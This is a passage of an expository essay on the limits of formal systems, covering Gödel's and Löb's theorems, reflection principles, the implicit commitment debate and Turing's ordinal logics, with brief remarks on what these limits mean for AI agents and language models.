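# Meta-level reasoning and external oracles as ways past a formal system's limits, and their use in AI

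## What a formal system can and cannot establish about itself

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. In the 1920s David Hilbert and his school hoped that such systems would settle every mathematical question, and that an elementary argument would show them to be free of contradiction. Work by Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s ended that hope. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions open, including whether it is consistent. Similarly, no program can correctly predict what every program will do, because some programs can compute the prediction about themselves and then do something else.

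Logicians have studied two ways past these limits. One is meta-level reasoning, or reasoning about a system from outside it, usually in a stronger system. The other is to consult an oracle, a source of answers that the system cannot compute for itself. Both have counterparts in artificial intelligence, where a system may have to decide whether to trust a rewritten version of itself, or may have to submit its work to an outside checker. How much either can achieve depends on what those limits are.

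### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. Seven simple axioms for these symbols make up a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction, the principle that if a formula holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. This adds infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but PA still counts as a formal system because a program can recognise them all.

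PA is only about numbers, but it can describe its own sentences because numbers can code text. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the string "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the string. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so it also has a code number. Since checking a proof is mechanical, for any formal system T containing Q there is an arithmetical formula that holds of x and y exactly when x codes a proof in T of the sentence coded by y. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate of T. Logicians write □A for the sentence that A has a proof in T.

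□A and T ⊢ A are easy to confuse because both mean that T proves A. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) explains that T ⊢ A is a statement people make about the system from outside it, while □A is a sentence of arithmetic that T itself can use in a proof.

Arithmetical sentences differ in how hard they are to settle. A Σ1 sentence states that some number passes a computable test. For example, "x² + y² = 2 has a solution in integers" is Σ1, and x = y = 1 shows that it is true. A Π1 sentence states that every number passes such a test. "x² + y² = 3 has no solution in integers" is Π1 and also true. Even Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, because verifying one example is enough. A single counterexample refutes a false Π1 sentence, but a true one may have no proof, because no finite amount of checking covers every number. Higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy have more alternations between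 "for all" and "there exists". "Beyond every number there is a pair of twin primes" has one alternation and is Π2.

A theory T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true sentences. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory need not be sound. The consistency of T can be expressed as the Π1 statement that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1.

### Programs that contain their own source code

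Self-reference is not itself forbidden, since a program can contain and use a complete copy of its own source code, even in a language with no command for fetching it. Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938 with his recursion theorem, which states that for every program F with two inputs there is a program R with one input, such that R on input x does what F does when given R's source code and x. Hadzilacos (2025) explains in *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, that a programmer may therefore pretend to have an instruction "GetSelf" that returns the code of the program being written.

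A program can print its own source, but not just by storing a text and printing it, because that prints only the stored text. The construction uses a program B that takes the source of any program M and writes the program "produce the text of M, then run M on that text". Given its own source, B writes the program Q*, which is "produce the text of B, then run B on that text". Running Q* therefore outputs Q*. For the full theorem, let C be the program that first runs B and then passes the result, together with x, to F. The program R is "produce the text of C, then run C on that text". When R runs, the B part of C turns the text of C into the text of R, so F receives the source of R.

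Arithmetic has a counterpart, the diagonal lemma. For every formula P(x) there is a sentence D such that T proves that D is equivalent to P applied to the code number of D. People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* cautions that the lemma shows only that the two sides provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The proofs below need only the same truth value.

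### Prediction and truth

Self-reference combined with negation can produce a contradiction. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts. One could then write a program that fetches its own code, runs H on it, and loops forever if H predicts that it halts, but halts if H predicts that it loops. H is wrong about this program, so H cannot exist. This result is the undecidability of the halting problem, which Turing proved in 1936 by a related argument. It rules out a predictor that is right about all programs, but many particular programs are still predictable. Hadzilacos uses the same technique to prove Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide in every case whether the set of inputs a program accepts has a given property, so long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

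One can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, but there is no general way to confirm that a program never halts, which is a Π1 statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, a program can list all the programs that halt, but no program can list all those that never halt. Incompleteness follows from this. If a consistent T containing Q proved "p never halts" for every p that never halts, one could decide whether any p halts by running it while searching through the proofs of T. Since no general method can decide this, some program runs forever without T proving that it does.

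The second limit is that a theory cannot define its own truth. A truth predicate for a theory T is a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A, T proves that True holds of the code of A if and only if A. Tarski showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a truth predicate in its own language. If T had one, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "L is not true", and T would be inconsistent. Provability can be defined in arithmetic, so provability and truth cannot coincide. Gödel first found incompleteness this way in 1930, then reworked the argument to avoid the notion of truth, which some philosophers around him in Vienna thought suspect. Tarski responded by defining truth for one language in another, richer one.

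### Consistency

The proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem constructs a sentence that T leaves undecided. Applying the diagonal lemma to unprovability gives a sentence G for which T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would also prove □G, since the proof of G can be checked within T, and it would derive ¬□G from G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. If a consistent T proved ¬G, it would prove □G even though G has no proof, so □G would be a false Σ1 sentence. So a theory that proves no false Σ1 sentences does not refute G either. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that T neither proves nor refutes as long as T is consistent.

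If T is consistent, G is true, since G is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G. The theorem concerns provability in one given system, so it does not show that there are truths nobody can prove, as is sometimes said. Any sentence that T neither proves nor refutes can be proved in some other system, if only by adding it to T as an axiom. But the enlarged system, if it is still consistent, also has a sentence it neither proves nor refutes, and the same is true of every further system extended in this way.

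The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent T with somewhat more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Write Con(T) for ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The idea is that T can carry out the first half of the argument above. For this the provability predicate must meet three conditions, which Hilbert and Paul Bernays set out in a clumsier form in 1939 and Martin Löb streamlined in 1955:

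1. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
2. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T ⊢ □A → □□A.

Since T proves G → ¬□G, the first two conditions give T ⊢ □G → □¬□G. The third gives T ⊢ □G → □□G. If both □G and ¬□G are provable, then so is a contradiction, so T ⊢ □G → □⊥. The contrapositive is T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, and ¬□G is equivalent to G. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, which a consistent T does not. Showing that PA meets the third condition is laborious, taking about a dozen pages according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

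A proof of Con(T) inside T would have reassured nobody, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, the second incompleteness theorem matters because it limits proofs of one theory's consistency in another. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so no weaker theory can prove it either. Hilbert had wanted exactly this kind of proof, in which a weaker theory establishes the consistency of a stronger one.

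The theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces another consistent theory. This new theory proves a falsehood, and even its own inconsistency, so consistency alone is a rather weak reason to trust what a theory proves.

### Löb's theorem

Ideally, a theory T would prove its own soundness. T cannot state its soundness in a single sentence, because that would require a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out. It can state it piecemeal, with one sentence □A → A for each A, meaning that if A is provable, then A. Löb's theorem (1955) states that T can prove □A → A only if it can already prove A itself.

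*Gödel II and Löb's theorem* derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem in a few lines. Suppose T proves □A → A but does not prove A. Let T′ be T with ¬A added as an axiom. T′ is consistent, because if ¬A led to a contradiction in T, then T would prove A. T′ still proves □A → A, and it has ¬A, so it proves ¬□A, which means that T has no proof of A. The same argument shows that "T has no proof of A" is equivalent to "T′ is consistent", and T′ can carry out that argument. So T′ is consistent and proves its own consistency, which the second theorem forbids. Hence T proves A.

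It is unclear who first saw this. In *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, Kadvany (2012) reports that the logician George Boolos credited Saul Kripke as "perhaps the first". In the same source, Smorynski (2012) recalls rediscovering the argument in the 1970s and hearing from Dana Scott that it was Georg Kreisel's, which Kreisel denied.

Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability. Since T proves □H → H, Löb's theorem makes H provable. The direct proof of the theorem resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume S, it follows that Santa Claus exists. This establishes S, so Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" and "Santa Claus exists" with A gives a sentence S such that T ⊢ S ↔ (□S → A). The three conditions give T ⊢ □S → □A. With the hypothesis □A → A, this yields □S → A, which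 is equivalent to S. So T proves S, hence □S, and hence A. The argument avoids the paradox because it needs □A → A as a premise, and T does not have that premise for most A. Taking A to be ⊥ gives Gödel's second theorem.

Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers always reach zero, is true but has no proof in Peano arithmetic (PA). By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does not prove even the statement "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". Likewise, an agent whose beliefs were the theorems of PA would not believe, of any statement it had not settled, that the statement holds if PA proves it.

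But Löb's theorem can also be used to prove that programs will cooperate. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma after reading its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to have to wait for the other. Let A be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves A, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates. PA can verify this, so PA ⊢ □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, and both programs cooperate. Programs that react to forecasts about each other can therefore sometimes be predicted, since the halting argument requires a program built to do the opposite of what is forecast.

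### What the theorems assume

The theorems have conditions, and some interesting theories fail to meet them. A program must be able to recognise the axioms. The set of all true arithmetical sentences is complete and consistent, but no program can list it, so it is not a formal system. The theory must also contain enough arithmetic. Q suffices for the first theorem, while the standard proofs of the second need something like primitive recursive arithmetic, which lies between Q and PA. A theory in another language, such as set theory, qualifies if that much arithmetic can be translated into it. Two theories that contain too little arithmetic, and are complete, are arithmetic with addition but no multiplication and Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both. The theory must also be consistent, and the second theorem and Löb's theorem need a provability predicate that meets the conditions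 above. With Rosser's artificial predicate, T can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

A trained neural network does not by itself meet these conditions. It is a large set of numerical weights that turn an input into an output, which for a language model is a set of probabilities for the next piece of text. It has no axioms, and nothing in it distinguishes statements it has proved from its other outputs. A formal system can be constructed from it, as *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) does for language models with fixed weights, but the paper must then assume that the resulting system is coherent and expressive enough. Coherence is doubtful for any model that gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, applies Rosser, Tarski and Löb to generative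 models only where a sufficiently expressive formal theory represents their reasoning component, and the argument depends mainly on that condition. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) offers Gödel's theorems only as a historical analogy to its own results.

*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) goes further and argues that language models are subject to the undecidability and incompleteness theorems because they compute only computable functions. This is right for undecidability, since a network runs on a computer and so can't answer every halting question correctly. Incompleteness applies less directly. A model can print "PA is consistent" and be right without having a proof, because Gödel's theorem restricts what PA can prove, not what a program can output.

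The limits on proof and computation apply to what a network writes. Levine notes that mathematical work with AI now often ends in a formal proof that a machine can check. Such a proof belongs to a specific formal system, regardless of who or what found it. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, no model of any size can prove PA's consistency within PA. No general procedure can determine, for every program a model might write, whether it halts.

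### Two routes past the limits

The first route is to move to a stronger theory. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel observed that anyone who perceives a system of axioms to be correct also perceives that it is consistent, which the axioms themselves do not prove. That insight can be added as a new axiom. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* does this with ZFC, adding Con(ZFC), then the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on through infinitely many stages. Reflection principles, which add sentences of the form □A → A, are a stronger version of the same step. Each new theory proves the-previous one consistent, but its own consistency has to be established by other means. The extra axiom therefore gives someone who doubts ZFC no reason to trust the enlarged theory.

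The second route leaves the theory unchanged and brings in answers from outside. In 1939 Turing considered machines that can query an oracle, for example about whether a given program halts, and receive the answer in a single step. Such a machine can solve problems that no ordinary program can. It uses the oracle's answers without proof that they are right, so the correctness of its results depends on the oracle.

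## Reflection principles: adding trust in a system as a new axiom

Anyone who uses PA to prove theorems presumably thinks those theorems are true. PA cannot prove this about itself, but one can add it as a family of new axioms, called reflection principles. Solomon Feferman, who studied them in a 1962 paper, said they express "a certain trust" in the axioms one already has.

### Con, Rfn and RFN

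The weakest way to state trust in a theory T is to state that T is consistent:

Con(T): ¬□⊥

Local reflection, Rfn(T), is an infinite list of axioms, one for each sentence A in the language of T:

Rfn(T): □A → A

Uniform reflection, RFN(T), has one axiom for each formula φ(x):

RFN(T): ∀x (□φ(ẋ) → φ(x))

Proofs contain names of numbers rather than the numbers themselves, so ẋ stands for the name of x. The axiom for φ means that, for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) holds.

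Taking A to be ⊥ turns local reflection into □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(T). A sentence is also a formula in which x does not occur, so every axiom of Rfn(T) is an axiom of RFN(T). Uniform reflection therefore implies local reflection, which implies consistency.

Consistency already guarantees reflection for Π1 sentences. Suppose a consistent T proves a Π1 sentence A. If A were false, some number would be a counterexample, T could prove this by computation, and T would refute A as well as prove it. So A is true. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that Con(T) is equivalent to reflection only for Π1 sentences.

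Full local reflection is stronger than Con(T). When A is ¬Con(T), the axiom is □¬Con(T) → ¬Con(T). Together with Con(T), this gives ¬□¬Con(T), which means that T + Con(T) is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so Con(T) does not imply Rfn(T) when T is sound.

*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives an example that separates local from uniform reflection. The example adds to arithmetic a new predicate P, the axioms P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, and the axiom "some number does not have P". The resulting theory is consistent, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms, and finitely many of these are compatible with some number lacking P. Local reflection does no harm here, since it yields P(0), P(1) and the rest one at a time, and the theory already has those. But uniform reflection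 (RFN) makes the theory inconsistent, because simple arithmetic shows that the theory proves P(n) for every n, so RFN gives ∀x P(x), which contradicts the last axiom. Even before reflection is added, the theory is ω-inconsistent, meaning that it proves each instance of a formula and also proves that there is an exception.

A consistent T cannot prove Con(T), so it cannot prove all of Rfn(T) or RFN(T) either. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance □A → A only when it already proves A. Halbach gives a shorter proof that T cannot prove the whole scheme Rfn(T). Suppose T proves every instance, and let G be the sentence for which T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Reflection gives □G → G, and the definition of G gives □G → ¬G. So T proves ¬□G, hence G, hence □G, and T is inconsistent. The step from G to □G needs only that T proves □A whenever it proves A. Rosser's artificial provability predicate also has this property,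 so even a consistent theory that proves a Rosser-style imitation of its own consistency cannot prove the matching reflection scheme.

### How much mathematics reflection adds

Uniform reflection is usually applied by showing that T proves φ(n) for every n, each time by a different proof, and then concluding ∀x φ(x). PA's consistency is an example. PA can prove that, for every number x, PA proves "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If x does not code such a proof, a computation confirms it. If x does, PA proves every statement, including this one. Selector proofs of consistency rely on this fact. PA cannot derive the general statement from all these instances, but RFN(PA) allows that step.

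The same step turns a weak theory into PA. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) has a symbol for every function that a program can compute with loops whose length is fixed before they start, and it allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Many logicians regard it as the formal version of the elementary reasoning that Hilbert wanted to rely on. Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection*, recount a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy from 1968:

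PRA + RFN(PRA) = PA

To see where the extra induction comes from, take any formula φ, and let ψ(n) be "if φ(0), and if φ(x) implies φ(x + 1) for every x, then φ(n)". For each particular n, PRA proves ψ(n) without induction by starting from φ(0) and applying the implication n times. These proofs get longer as n grows, and no single one covers every n, but PRA can prove that such a proof exists for every n. Uniform reflection then gives ∀n ψ(n), which is the induction axiom for φ. In the other direction, PA proves every axiom of RFN(PRA), so PRA with RFN(PRA) added proves the same theorems as PA.

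Daniel Leivant found that the correspondence holds level by level. Let IΣn be the part of PA that has induction only for Σn formulas, those that begin with "there exists" and have n alternating blocks of quantifiers. Leivant's result, for n ≥ 2, matched IΣn with a restricted form of reflection over PRA. Lev Beklemishev extended it to n = 1 by starting from elementary arithmetic (EA), a weaker theory with addition, multiplication and exponentiation:

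EA + RFN(EA) for Σn+1 formulas = IΣn

The index is one higher on the left because ψ(n) is Σn+1 when φ is Σn. In that case "φ(x) implies φ(x + 1) for every x" is Πn+1, and it appears in the "if" part of ψ(n). Cordón–Franco and colleagues also show that this amount of reflection is equivalent to a stronger consistency statement, that EA stays consistent when any true Πn+1 sentence is added to it.

Adding a reflection principle for PA gives a theory stronger than PA, and an ordinal can measure how much stronger. The ordinals continue the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such finite towers of ω is ε0. Numbers can code the ordinals below ε0, so PA can prove facts about their order. Transfinite induction up to ε0 is the scheme that if φ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then φ holds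 of every ordinal below ε0. Over PA, this scheme is equivalent to RFN(PA).

Both directions rest on Gerhard Gentzen's work of the 1930s. *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) recounts that Gentzen proved PA consistent using only elementary means and the assumption that there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε0. PA proves transfinite induction up to each finite tower of ω separately. It can also verify that it has such a proof for every height of tower, so adding RFN(PA) makes induction up to ε0 provable. That is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot prove. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) shows that repeating uniform reflection makes it possible to prove induction along longer orderings too.

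Adding the reflection principle RFN(PRA) to PRA yields all of PA. Someone who already accepts PRA therefore commits to a stronger theory by accepting the principle, even though it can seem only to state what they already believed.

### Reflecting on an unsound theory

If T is sound, so is T + RFN(T), because each new axiom only states that something holds if T proves it. This is not guaranteed for an unsound T, even if T is consistent.

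Let T again be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", and assume PA is consistent, which makes T consistent too. T proves its own inconsistency, because any proof of a contradiction in PA is also a proof in T. Adding Con(T) therefore produces a contradiction, as does adding Rfn(T) or RFN(T), which both imply Con(T). Con(T) is true, but adding it makes T inconsistent because T already contains a false axiom.

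Anyone who adds the reflection principle RFN(T) to a system T needs a prior reason to think that T is sound, because the principle expresses trust in T without justifying it. The same is true of an agent that adopts reflection in order to trust a successor with the same proof system, since reflection does not remove any false axiom they share.

### Proving reflection with a truth predicate

One can also try to prove that T is sound, which requires a richer language. Tarski's theorem does not prevent us from adding to PA a new predicate, True, that applies only to sentences in which True does not itself occur. The theory CT(PA) has these axioms for it:

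- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
- A ∧ B is true if and only if A and B are both true.
- ∀v φ(v) is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n.

It also allows induction for formulas that contain True.

CT(PA) proves that PA is sound by showing that PA's axioms are true and its rules of inference preserve truth. Because PA has infinitely many induction axioms, the proof handles them all at once by applying induction to the formula "φ(x) is true", with φ as a variable. Induction on the length of proofs then shows that every theorem of PA is true, a single sentence called the global reflection principle. For each formula φ, CT(PA) also proves that, for every n, φ(n) is true if and only if φ(n). Using this equivalence to eliminate the word "true" from global reflection gives RFN(PA).

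The proof depends on induction for the new predicate. Without that induction, adding the four truth axioms to PA yields no new arithmetical theorems. Accepting CT(PA) therefore means accepting more than PA, and this is not obviously easier than accepting RFN(PA) directly. In *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Heck (2025) suggests that soundness proofs have the more modest role of explaining why reflection principles are true, rather than justifying belief in them. The proof for PA does this rather well. It shows someone who already trusts RFN(PA) that the principle holds because the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth.

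### The implicit commitment thesis

Many logicians have thought that no proof of a theory's consistency is necessary, since it seems incoherent to accept a theory while doubting its consistency. Walter Dean called this idea the implicit commitment thesis. It holds that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements, usually reflection principles, that the axioms do not prove.

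The obvious argument for it goes through truth. If I accept the axioms, I should accept that they are true, and so I should accept that whatever follows from them is true. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this makes the commitment explicit, because someone who accepts both T and a theory of truth for T can simply prove the reflection principle. The question is then what justifies the theory of truth. Brauer replaces truth with mathematical certainty, meaning the absence of any mathematical reason for doubt, and argues as follows:

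1. A person is mathematically certain of the axioms of T, under a description that the person understands.
2. A reason to doubt something that follows from the axioms is also a reason to doubt the axioms.
3. A reason to doubt □A → A would have to involve a plausible scenario in which the axioms prove A and yet A is false.
4. In such a scenario some axiom would be false too, so by the first premise there is no such scenario, and the person can be certain of □A → A.

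Brauer uses Robinson arithmetic as his example and asks the sceptic what mathematical grounds there could be for doubting its axioms. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is not a counterexample, because nobody is certain of the added axiom. The argument yields only local reflection. Extending it to uniform reflection would require the person to know that every number has a name, which would exclude the nonstandard models of arithmetic, those with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

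Few mathematical theories are certain in this sense, and the argument does not extend easily to ordinary justified belief, for a reason Brauer credits to an anonymous referee. Suppose that anyone justified in believing a theory's axioms is also in a position to be justified in believing whatever they prove. An inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, which nobody is ever justified in believing, so nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That is hard to accept, because Gottlob Frege seems to have had good reasons for his system of logic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

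Weaker versions apply more widely. Accepting a theory partly means relying on it in one's reasoning, which makes little sense if the theory proves everything. Brauer replies that this is a practical reason to presuppose consistency, not evidence for it. An inconsistent theory could even work perfectly well if its shortest proof of a contradiction were too long for anyone to write down. Horsten and Leigh (2017), in *Truth is Simple*, hold that people are often entitled to believe reflection principles without having a justification for them. Such an entitlement is easier to have than a justification, but it gives the belief weaker support.

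Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment*, defend the thesis for uniform reflection, using neither truth nor certainty. They start from two premises about what someone who is justified in believing T is committed to:

- **Invariance.** If there is a simple method, verifiable in EA, for turning every proof in T′ into a proof in T, then whoever believes T has all the commitments that come with T′.
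- **Axiomatic reflection.** If EA proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then whoever believes T is committed to ∀x φ(x).

Each premise can be satisfied by itself without adding anything that T does not prove, but together they give RFN(T). Let θ(p, n) be "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)". T proves every instance of θ, because if p codes a proof of φ(n), then T proves φ(n), and if it does not, T proves that it does not. Let T′ be EA with all these instances added as axioms. Proofs in T′ convert easily into proofs in T, so by invariance the commitments of T′ are commitments of T. By axiomatic reflection, T′ brings a commitment to θ(p, n) for all p and n at once, which is the uniform reflection axiom for φ.

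The conclusion needs both premises, so someone who wants to avoid it can reject either one. Invariance seems the more doubtful. T′ has no theorems that T lacks, but its list of axioms was written to express the soundness of T case by case. A person who believes T because of what T's axioms state about numbers may have no view about that list.

Dean objects to the thesis because some respectable positions in the philosophy of mathematics seem to be "epistemically stable", meaning that they give a coherent reason for accepting a certain theory and no reason for accepting anything stronger. William Tait identified Hilbert's elementary reasoning with PRA. By the theorem of Kreisel and Lévy, a follower of Hilbert who accepted RFN(PRA) would have to accept all of PA, including induction for formulas with any number of quantifiers, which the position was meant to do without. Daniel Isaacson argued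 that PA captures exactly what one can see to be true by understanding the natural numbers. Someone who holds this view can accept PA and still treat induction up to ε0 as a separate question.

Brauer gives much the same reply about Tait as Łełyk and Nicolai do. Someone at Hilbert's elementary standpoint can accept each theorem of PRA but cannot grasp the general notion of a primitive recursive function, and so never accepts PRA as a whole. The thesis applies only to theories that a person accepts under some description. I think this reply succeeds, but it means we learn nothing from the thesis about a case where it was supposed to be informative.

 

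Isaacson's position is harder to dismiss, because a person who holds it does know what the axioms of PA are. Łełyk and Nicolai conclude from this that the position is still unstable, since nobody can accept PA without a general notion of what counts as one of its axioms. Their argument assumes little else, but it does assume invariance, which a defender of Isaacson could reject for the reason given above. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis, but defends a slightly weaker version.

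Halbach raises a different worry, the "overthinking" objection. If accepting a theory brings a commitment to its reflection principles, then accepting a reasonable theory could bring a commitment to a contradiction. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a weak example of this because it is not a reasonable theory. Halbach's better example has infinitely many numbered truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences whose own truth predicates have higher numbers, so no predicate applies to sentences that contain it. Every arithmetical theorem of the theory is true, yet adding uniform reflection makes the theory inconsistent. A defender of the thesis can reply that this theory is unreasonable too, but Halbach points out that they then have to explain what makes a theory reasonable. Requiring that a theory be consistent with its own reflection principle would make the thesis trivial.

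Heck examines a sample of the arguments for the thesis and finds them all inadequate. Halbach goes further and suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On this account, people who accept PA are quick to assume that its axioms describe a structure of numbers, or to accept a theory of truth for its language. They build an informal soundness proof from these assumptions, forget that they made them, and take the reflection principle to have been part of accepting PA. This would explain why reflection seems much more obvious for PA than for the theory with infinitely many truth predicates, where nobody has a clear picture of what would make the axioms true. If Halbach is right, the reason for accepting RFN(PA) comes from the assumption that PA describes the natural numbers, and not from PA alone. That assumption is a good one, so RFN(PA) remains just as credible.

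## Transfinite progressions: repeating the reflection step

Since PA + Con(PA) cannot prove its own consistency either, one can add that statement too, and keep going. Turing studied how far this can go in his doctoral thesis, supervised by Church and published as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He wanted to "avoid as far as possible the effects of Gödel's theorem" and asked whether every true statement about numbers can be proved at some stage of the process. The answer is yes for a large class of statements, but the proof relies on a trick that makes the result nearly useless for finding anything out.

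### Ordinals and their notations

After infinitely many additions, one can combine them all into a single theory and then add the consistency of that theory too. Numbering these stages requires ordinals, which measure the lengths of well-orders. A linear order is a well-order if no sequence of its elements descends forever. The natural numbers in their usual order have length ω. Moving 0 to the end gives 1, 2, 3, ..., 0, which has length ω + 1, and putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives length ω + ω. An ordinal with another immediately before it, such as ω + 1, is called a successor. A nonzero ordinal with none immediately before it, such as ω, is called a limit.

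An ordinal is computable if it is the length of a well-order of numbers for which a program can determine which numbers belong to the order and which of any two comes first. All the ordinals named so far, including ε0, are computable. The computable ordinals eventually run out, because there are only countably many programs.

The axioms of an arithmetical theory can mention numbers but not ordinals, so each stage needs a number to name it. Kleene devised the usual system of names, which logicians call O. It has three rules:

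- 0 is a notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for α, then suc(a) is a notation for α + 1.
- If a program e halts on every input, and its outputs e(0), e(1), e(2), ... are notations that each lie below the next, then lim(e) is a notation for the smallest ordinal above all of theirs.

Here a lies below b if the rules build b from a. Both suc(a) and lim(e) are numbers, for example 2^a and 3 × 5^e. Every finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because infinitely many programs produce an increasing list of finite notations. One program might output the notations for 0, 1, 2, ... and another those for 0, 2, 4, ....

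To tell whether a number belongs to O, one has to know that a program halts on every input, that its outputs are notations, and that the programs inside those notations meet the same conditions. No program can decide this, and no formula of arithmetic even defines O. *Truth and Turing* notes that a definition has to refer to all sets of numbers.

A consistency progression over PA assigns a theory to each number:

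T₀ = PA

T_suc(a) = T_a + Con(T_a)

T_lim(e) = all the axioms of T_e(0), T_e(1), T_e(2), ...

The definition refers to itself, since Con(T_a) mentions the theories being defined, but the recursion theorem allows this. Replacing Con with Rfn or RFN gives a progression based on local or uniform reflection. If PA is sound, then T_a is sound for every a in O, by induction on the ordinal that a names.

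The definition also covers numbers outside O, and the theories assigned to them can be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives the example of a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). T_lim(e) then contains T_suc(lim(e)), which proves that T_lim(e) is consistent. So T_lim(e) proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent. Turing's proof deliberately uses this.

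### One ordinal, many theories

The theory at stage ω + 1 depends on the notation chosen for ω. At stage ω, all notations give theories with the same theorems, since each contains every finite stage. Stage ω + 1 adds a statement that the stage ω theory is consistent, and a sentence of arithmetic can refer to an infinite set of axioms only through a program that lists them. Two programs may list the same axioms even though PA cannot prove that they do. The resulting consistency statements are then both true, but PA may be unable to prove them equivalent.

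Similarly, the set of counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem is empty, but mathematicians did not know this until the 1990s. Turing saw the difficulty and treated a limit theory as depending on "the rules of formation" of the sequence as well as the theories in it.

### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence θ there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that T_a proves θ. A program can compute this notation from θ.

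Let θ be the statement that every number passes some computable test. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that has access to its own code and works as follows. On input n, it tests the numbers from 0 to n. If they all pass, it outputs the notation for n. If any of them fails, it outputs suc(lim(e)). The proof then goes through four steps:

1. Suppose θ is true. Then e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, ..., so lim(e) is a notation for ω and suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1.
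2. Suppose instead that some number m fails the test. From input m onwards, e outputs suc(lim(e)). T_lim(e) therefore contains T_suc(lim(e)), which includes the axiom Con(T_lim(e)). So T_lim(e) proves its own consistency and is inconsistent.
3. It follows that if T_lim(e) is consistent, θ is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, including the use of Gödel's second theorem, so PA proves Con(T_lim(e)) → θ.
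4. T_suc(lim(e)) contains PA and has Con(T_lim(e)) as an axiom. It therefore proves θ.

Steps 2 to 4 do not assume that θ is true, so T_suc(lim(e)) proves θ either way. If θ is false, the theory is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. The truth of θ matters only because it determines whether suc(lim(e)) is a notation, and hence whether there is any reason to believe what the theory proves.

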